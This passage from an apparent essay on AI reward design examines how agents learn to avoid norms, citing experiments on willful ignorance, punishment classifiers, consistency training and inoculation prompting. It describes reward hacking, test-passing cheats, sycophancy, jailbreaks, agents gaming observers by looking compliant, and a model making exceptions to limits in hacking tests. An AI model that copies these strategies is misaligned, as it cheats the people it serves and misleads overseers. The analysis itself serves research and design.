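If the policy follows the reward exactly, the remaining danger is reward misspecification, meaning that the reward omits or mismeasures something the designer cares about. A weak agent may never discover the error, but a strong one searches more of the possible actions and is more likely to find those that score well because of it.

The reward for Harvest contains such an error. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. With four other agents, each point by which one of them is ahead then lowers an agent's score by 5/4, or 1.25 points. A fine takes 1 point from the sender and 50 from the target. If the target is far enough ahead and nobody else is ahead, the fine closes the gap by 49 points and raises the sender's score by about 60. The function doesn't account for why the other agent is ahead, so fining an agent that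 found a good patch and harvested it carefully raises the sender's score as much as fining one with the same lead that stripped its patch bare. The fines did make harvesting sustainable in these experiments, but the group lost a huge amount of reward to them.

Misspecification can also bring back willful ignorance. Return to the hidden-payoff game and suppose that the agent now loses 50 cents for every dollar by which the recipient falls short of $5. If the trainer always counts the shortfall, the agent looks. But the trainer may know only what is in the agent's records, as a shop might if it scored refund decisions from the case file. The shortfall then counts only if the agent looked:

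| Plan | Shortfall always counts | Shortfall counts only if the agent looked |
|---|---|---|
| Choose A without looking | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| Look, then choose the better option | 5.5 | 5.5 |

Under the second reward, the agent does best by leaving the payoff hidden, even though it has no self-image to protect or norm to get around. The shop meant to reward good outcomes but rewarded only recorded ones, so an agent that maximizes this reward well will learn to keep bad outcomes from being recorded. The earlier conclusion that a generous agent gains nothing from ignorance therefore depends on the trainer learning what happened to the recipient even when the agent does not.

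### A reward based on norms

A reward built on Krupka and Weber's function, V(π(a)) + γ × N(a), can tell taking from not giving, but it makes the agent's choices less predictable. Anyone can still compute the agent's choice if N comes from a fixed table of ratings for recorded facts. But if a model estimates N from a description, whoever writes the description can influence the reward as well as the policy.

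A norm-based reward also loses the guarantee that free information does no harm. Take V as the number of dollars and γ = 2, and suppose that raters give these invented scores in the hidden-payoff game:

- 0.4 for choosing the option that is better for the recipient after looking
- −0.8 for choosing A after learning that interests conflict
- 0.2 for choosing A without looking

If the agent looks, it chooses B in a conflict for a score of 5.8 and A otherwise for a score of 6.8, which averages 6.3. Without looking, it gets 6 + 2 × 0.2 = 6.4, so it stays ignorant. If raters scored uninformed choices below 0.15, it would look. An agent that strongly optimizes this reward will search for acts that raters judge leniently, such as leaving quietly with the money, which some people in dictator games already do.

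Agents can also learn norms from punishment instead of ratings. *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2021) studied groups of eight agents in a world with many kinds of berries, one of them poisonous. Each berry was worth 4 points, but some time after eating the poisonous kind, an agent got only 1 point for each further berry. The delay made it hard to learn which berry was poisonous, and without a rule the agents never learned to avoid it.

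In another version, eating the poisonous berry left a mark that only other agents could see. An agent that punished a marked agent gained 15 points and its target lost 35, while an agent that punished an unmarked agent lost 20 points. The agents first learned to punish marked agents and then to avoid the poisonous berry. When the researchers also banned a harmless berry, the agents learned to avoid the poisonous one faster, apparently because they got more practice at punishing. The extra ban raised the group's total reward only in the middle of training.

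The researchers had chosen both rules, so an observer could know in advance what the group would punish. But the agents couldn't tell the useful rule from the pointless one, because they earned the same reward for enforcing either.

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, let the rules emerge. They point out that many rewards for cooperation, including inequity aversion, require agents to see one another's rewards. Companies may want to keep those private, and a human driver can't broadcast a reward at all but can honk at bad driving. Each of their agents therefore watched who punished whom and trained a classifier, a program that estimated how likely the group was to punish what it saw. The agent then received an extra reward for each punishment it gave:

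- +α if the classifier put the chance of group disapproval at 50% or more
- −β if it put the chance below 50%

In most of the experiments, β was twice α. Agents also had an incentive to avoid punishment, so they had a reason to comply as well as to enforce.

In one game, agents could replant berry bushes in red, green or blue, and each color grew faster the more common it was. Half the agents preferred red berries and half preferred green. Groups with the classifier were better at settling on one color and earned more on average. But training magnified whatever pattern of punishment appeared early by chance, and some groups settled on blue, which no agent preferred. Knowing every formula and every agent's tastes would not have been enough to predict which color a group would enforce.

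The classifier also relied on an agent's color, which matched the berry it had last planted and could turn gray after it ate. Turning gray usually exposed free riders, but an agent could plant one berry of the approved color and look like a contributor until it next turned gray. A hard maximizer would have a reason to learn to do this, because the punishment depends on what others see.

Norms learned in this way also have to stop changing at some point. Vinitsky and colleagues stopped training the classifier after 50 million steps. When they kept training it in a second game, about cleaning up pollution, the group's earnings rose early and then quickly fell. One possible reason is that once agents stop doing something forbidden, the classifier gets no more examples of it and stops predicting that the group disapproves. But a frozen classifier will keep applying an old norm after people have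 changed their minds. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* raises the same concern about training agents on children's stories, because a story written 20 years ago may teach ideas about parenting that people have since given up.

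## Whether an agent can keep the sensitivity and lose the avoidance

A reward based on human ratings can teach an agent not to take a stranger's $5, but it can also teach it to leave the game with all $10. In Krupka and Weber's formula, both behaviors come from the same term, the appropriateness rating N(a), because raters judge taking harshly and leaving mildly.

The weights estimated from their dictators are 0.656 for each dollar and 1.858 for the rating. With these weights, leaving with $10 (rated −0.07) scores 6.43, staying and keeping the $10 (rated −0.80) scores 5.07, and splitting it equally (rated 0.87) scores 4.90.

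The same term also accounts for chosen ignorance. Krupka and Weber had people rate the acts in the hidden-payoff game too. Combined with weights from the other games, those ratings predict that many dictators will not look at the hidden payoffs. So a designer who copies all the human ratings gets an agent that respects possession but also avoids norms in two ways.

### Changing the rating or the weight

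If the designer lowers the rating for leaving to −0.80, the same as for keeping everything, leaving scores 5.07 and the agent gains nothing by it. But the agent still doesn't share, because keeping all $10 scores higher than the equal split. The equal split would score highest only if both selfish acts had ratings below about −0.90.

The designer could instead leave the ratings alone and make the agent care more about them. With the same value on money, the agent's behavior depends on its weight on the ratings:

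- Below 1.96, it keeps everything if it has to stay and leaves with everything if it can.
- Between 1.96 and 3.49, it splits equally if it has to stay but still leaves if it can.
- Above 3.49, it splits equally in both cases.

A weight of 3.5 would therefore stop the agent from taking the exit without overriding anyone's ratings. But such an agent would give up about $10.67 to do something very appropriate instead of something very inappropriate, nearly twice what the average dictator would. It would also put more value on every other difference in the ratings. For example, the difference between giving $2 and taking $3 is worth about 65 cents to the average dictator and $1.23 to this agent. If loaded words change the ratings, they will affect this agent almost twice as strongly too. And no weight helps where raters judge an evasion as favorably as honest compliance.

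Lowering one rating is more precise, but the designer then has to explain why they trust the raters about taking but overrule them about leaving. Disliking the result isn't a good enough reason, since it would justify changing any rating. Using the raters' most common answer, "somewhat inappropriate", instead of their average doesn't help much either, because leaving still scores 5.94.

The earlier test, under which a difference is real if it gives someone a claim or gives the agent evidence, provides a better reason. Taking passes the test because the stranger already had the money and so has a claim to it. Leaving differs from keeping only because the recipient never hears of the game. That spares some disappointment but doesn't cancel a claim, just as a shop that owes a customer $40 still owes it if she never finds out.

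If the recipient has no claim to an experimenter's $10, then keeping the money hardly deserves a rating of −0.80 either. The argument supports rating the two acts about the same, but it doesn't settle what the rating should be.

### Requiring the agent to look

Spiekermann defines the duty to find things out by reference to a reasonable and well-meaning person. As a design rule, this means an agent must check whenever, for a well-meaning agent, the benefits of checking outweigh the drawbacks.

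The designer has to set how much the rule counts other people's interests, rather than leave that to the agent's own values. An agent that cares too little about the recipient to give up the $6 gains nothing by looking, so a rule based on the agent's own values would excuse the agents that care least from looking.

When checking is easy, the designer could enforce the duty by scoring an uninformed choice as if the agent had known the worst outcome would occur. With the previous section's invented ratings, choosing A without looking was rated 0.2, and staying ignorant scored 6.4, compared with 6.3 for looking. If that choice is instead rated −0.8, the same as knowingly hurting the recipient, staying ignorant scores only 4.4. The trainer doesn't have to guess the agent's motives, because it can check a log to see whether the agent opened the record.

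There is little direct evidence that a duty to inquire works. Spiekermann wrote in 2013 that researchers knew little about the effects of strengthening norms of inquiry. He cites an experiment by Cappelen and co-authors in which dictators gave more after thinking about several principles of fairness, and work by Haisley and Weber in which reminding people of their own principles sometimes removed their bias entirely. But the participants in both studies were already well informed. In Tafveez's experiment, two models paid for safety evidence more often when they had to fix any problem they found, but they were under no duty to look for that evidence.

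An agent could also obey the rule but consult a bad source, like the employer who asked only the employee's enemy. The rule should therefore name the source, or require the agent to use the source that someone with no stake in the answer would consult. Looking can also wrong someone. A refund agent should open the tracking record, but it shouldn't search a customer's private messages to find out whether she was home. An agent needs some sensitivity to context to apply the duty well.

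The duty does nothing about quiet exit, because a dictator who leaves already knows all the payoffs. But it makes some labels matter less, since an agent that has read the tracking record has little reason to care whether the customer wrote "lost" or "late".

### Asking what the other person would accept

Levine and colleagues proposed that people judge cases about Hank and his neighbor's property by imagining a negotiation. Their second study tested whether people were thinking about agreement. Hank could earn $1 million by repainting the house of Steve, a stranger he had picked from the phone book and could not contact. He had also read about Carol, another stranger, whose house someone had repainted by mistake. If people only wanted Hank to share his luck with those who had suffered the same damage, they should have treated Steve and Carol alike. Of 163 participants, 42.3% wanted Hank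 to accept the offer and pay only Steve, and none wanted him to pay only Carol, so Hank seems to owe something to the person whose consent he lacked. Only 1.8% wanted him to give the money to charity, which would probably have done more good.

An agent could use the same method, keeping to a rule unless the people it protects would accept an exception. The method gives sensible answers in the three cases that matter here:

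- A stranger would not agree to lose $3 for nothing, so the agent keeps its respect for possession.
- A recipient would want the agent to look at hidden payoffs. A dictator who takes A without looking leaves the recipient $3 on average, while one who looks and then chooses fairly leaves $5. Looking costs the dictator 50 cents on average, so the recipient could make up the loss and still be $1.50 better off.
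- If there is a rule that dictators should share, no recipient would waive it so that the dictator could leave with everything. If there is no such rule, the dictator needs nobody's permission to leave or to keep the money.

Leaving and keeping have similar outcomes whether or not the rule exists, so the designer has a second reason to rate them about the same. A recipient who was going to get nothing anyway might prefer not to hear about it, but that would justify a small difference in the ratings, not one of 0.73.

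The agent may imagine whichever answer suits its goal. Levine and colleagues give the example of someone who decides that his neighbor never liked the lawn and would welcome the bleach. An agent under orders to keep payouts low might predict that customers won't mind. It should ask the customer when it can. When it can't, a separate model that isn't given information about which answer saves the shop money could predict the customer's answer, though that model may have the same biases as the agent.

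People's judgments also depend on whom they imagine. In two further samples totaling 727 participants, more people wanted Hank to paint the neighbor's house and share the money when the neighbor was reasonable than when he was unreasonable and likely to refuse. An agent that copies this would respect a stubborn owner's refusal even if the deal would have left the owner better off. The agent would still upset many people, since 41.7% of participants in the Steve and Carol study wanted Hank to turn the offer down.

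Imagining a negotiation gets harder as more people are affected. Levine and colleagues suspect that people then use shortcuts, such as asking what would happen if everyone felt free to do the same. This shortcut suits an agent with many copies, because whatever one copy permits itself, the others will probably do too. But an agent that imagined a negotiation over every rule would lose the speed and predictability that make rules useful, so it should save such negotiations for unusual cases.

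### Training for the same answer

Once a designer decides that two descriptions are equivalent, training can push the agent to treat them alike. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied such training to sycophancy and jailbreaks. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. A jailbreak is text that gets a model to grant a request it would normally refuse, for example by placing the request in a role-playing story.

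The researchers started with a plain request, the clean prompt, and added text that should not affect the answer. They then trained the model to answer the longer prompt as it had answered the clean one, so nobody had to write the target answers. In a second method, they trained the model to keep its activations, the numbers it computes internally, on the longer prompt close to what they had been on the clean prompt.

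| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67.8% | 98.1% |
| Trained to match answers | 2.9% | 73.1% |
| Trained to match activations | 52.2% | 95.2% |

The model that resisted jailbreaks best also refused about a quarter of the harmless requests. These requests were designed to resemble jailbreaks, so ordinary users would probably see far fewer refusals, and Irpan and colleagues expect that adding suitable examples to the training would help. Still, a refund agent that has learned to ignore "lost" might similarly ignore the customer's account of searching the neighbors' porches.

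Training on matching answers reduced sycophancy only a little in Gemini 2.5 Flash, which resisted the user's wrong suggestion 86.0% of the time before training and 89.2% afterward. The smaller Gemma 3 4B improved from 62.1% to 74.0%.

People still have to choose the clean prompts and the text that the model should ignore, because the training only enforces their decision about which differences matter. A designer who pairs "give $2" with "take $3" will train away respect for possession. Pairing "steal" with "boost" when the recipient never held the 50 cents removes only a response to the word. Neither word is neutral enough for a clean prompt, so the designer would have to write one, perhaps by listing who held what and who ends up with what.

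Consistency training also teaches the model to repeat its response to the clean prompt under other wordings, even if that response is wrong. If a refund agent rejects plainly worded claims without opening the record, it will learn to do the same with every other wording. In their work on jailbreaks, Irpan and colleagues guarded against this by using only requests that the model had refused without the added jailbreak text.

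In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) trained open models to misbehave in one of four ways, then applied seven kinds of consistency training, including the two from Google DeepMind. Matching answers reduced reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, by 48.5 percentage points on average, and matching activations reduced it by 55.2. But the same methods raised sycophancy by 10.0 and 18.8 points, respectively. The increase from matching answers could be chance, since sycophancy fell in 7 of the 20 runs. With matched activations, it fell in only 2 of 20.

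Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training weakens habits that vary from case to case and strengthens uniform ones. Their sycophantic models followed a fixed pattern of approval and praise, while their reward-hacking models tried many different tricks. Repeated training on the models' own answers may explain some of the drop in reward hacking, because a simpler method that didn't compare answers also reduced it, by 7.1 points.

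An agent that skips the tracking record whenever possible is behaving consistently, so consistency training could well entrench the habit. But neither study tested a model that avoids information, and *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) lists only sycophancy, jailbreaks and drift from an assigned persona as earlier uses of consistency training.

### Telling the model that an exploit is allowed

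Developers may be unable to remove every bad example from their training data. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, leave the examples in and change the instructions that go with them. In one experiment, they trained models on programs that cheated by passing one visible test without solving the problem. For some models, they added an instruction asking for that kind of program. When they removed the instruction, these models cheated less than models trained on the same programs without the instruction.

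The likely reason is that the instruction asks for the cheating, so the model can learn to cheat only when told to, rather than whenever someone asks for a program. With two of the four instructions, the model wrote correct programs more often after training than before, even though every program in the training data was an example of cheating.

The method depends on sensitivity to labels, since the training answers are identical in both versions and only a sentence in the prompt changes what the model learns from them. This makes the method selective, which is useful here. In another experiment, restaurant reviews that mentioned ambiance always had high scores, and the researchers wanted the model not to rely on that link. Telling the model during training that such reviews scored higher worked well, while instructions that named food or shoe size instead did much worse.

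A designer could try something similar with records of human choices. Wherever a dictator leaves to avoid sharing, the designer would add an instruction to get out of sharing if possible, but would not change the examples of giving and taking. If the method carried over, the agent would learn to respect possession without learning to leave. Wichers and colleagues tested cheating on programs, the restaurant reviews, sycophancy and toxic language, but did not run this experiment or one on willful ignorance.

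Small changes in wording can greatly weaken the effect. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced sycophancy, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective. Instructions that produce the bad behavior more strongly before training tend to work better, and the correlation was between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases tested. This way of choosing instructions failed in the fifth case because the model didn't follow them to begin with.

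Certain prompts may also bring the unwanted habit back. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, trained models on insecure code while telling them that they were malicious. The models behaved well under ordinary instructions, but telling them "You are evil" easily brought the bad behavior back. Telling them that they wrote secure code also did so to some extent. Wichers and colleagues found that two of their six models became more willing to misbehave when asked, though they think that adding examples of refusals would reduce this risk.

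Inoculation prompting has a serious weakness for an agent with a habit of avoiding norms, because a manager who writes "find a way out of paying" might revive the habit that training had suppressed. Vaid's agents treated an "accepted" label on a teammate's work as permission to cheat, and inoculation prompting further trains a model to link misconduct to permission. The method also works only against excuses that the designer can name in advance. Wichers and colleagues tested it only on models that imitate written examples, although they mention work by Azarbal and co-authors that applied the idea to reinforcement learning.

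### Principles with a few fixed rules

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude combines explained principles with a few hard limits, and the two suit different parts of the problem. Explaining why promises and possession matter can help an agent in situations nobody listed, while a fixed rule gives it less room to argue that a burdensome norm doesn't apply.

An agent that reasons from principles has more room to make exceptions for itself. In the constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to be especially careful before concluding that an instruction or safeguard doesn't apply in a given case. This is close to a warning against norm avoidance, but Claude still has to judge its own exceptions. In the British tests using hacking exercises, Claude Mythos Preview recognized the limits and made exceptions to them anyway.

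A shop could add a fixed rule such as "Open the tracking record before rejecting a claim." Anthropic reserves its own hard limits for extreme cases, so a company using the model would have to write narrower rules itself. The shop's rule would need a fallback when the tracking system is down, such as passing the claim to a person. It would also need a check that the agent uses what it reads, because an agent can open a record and ignore it.

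It is hard to tell how much the constitution itself helps. Recent Claude models cheated far less than several rivals in Gray Swan's tests, but OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which doesn't use Anthropic's document, cheated even less. To measure the effect, a developer would have to train the same model with and without the relevant passages, then give both versions tasks that offer a convenient excuse to cheat.

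### Which proposals act on which trait

Consistency training affects framing sensitivity, while the duty to find out and inoculation prompting mainly affect norm avoidance. Hypothetical agreement and written principles can affect both, because they give the agent a way to decide which differences matter and which excuses fail.

| Proposal | Effect on framing sensitivity | Effect on norm avoidance |
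|---|---|---|
| Duty to find out | Weakens labels that stand for checkable facts | Targets chosen ignorance, but not quiet exit |
| Hypothetical agreement | Keeps differences that matter to those affected | Counts against ignorance and exit, if the agent predicts fairly |
| Consistency training | Reduces whichever differences the designer lists | May entrench an existing habit |
| Inoculation prompting | Relies on it | Suppresses an excuse the designer can name, but a prompt may revive it |
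| Written principles | Explain which differences matter | Fixed rules can block known excuses |

A designer who combines them should probably leave consistency training until late. Africa and Mani advise developers to correct uniform faults such as sycophancy first and test the model again afterward. For the refund agent, that means getting it to open the record reliably before training it to ignore the difference between "lost" and "late".

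The shop could then test the agent on claims that differ in only three ways: whether the customer writes "lost" or "late", whether the tracking record is on the screen or one click away, and whether the record shows that the courier lost the parcel. Only what the record shows should change the payout. If the customer's word changes it, relabeling a claim still sways the agent. If the agent pays less often when the record is a click away, it may still be avoiding the facts, and the shop can check the log to see whether it opened the record.
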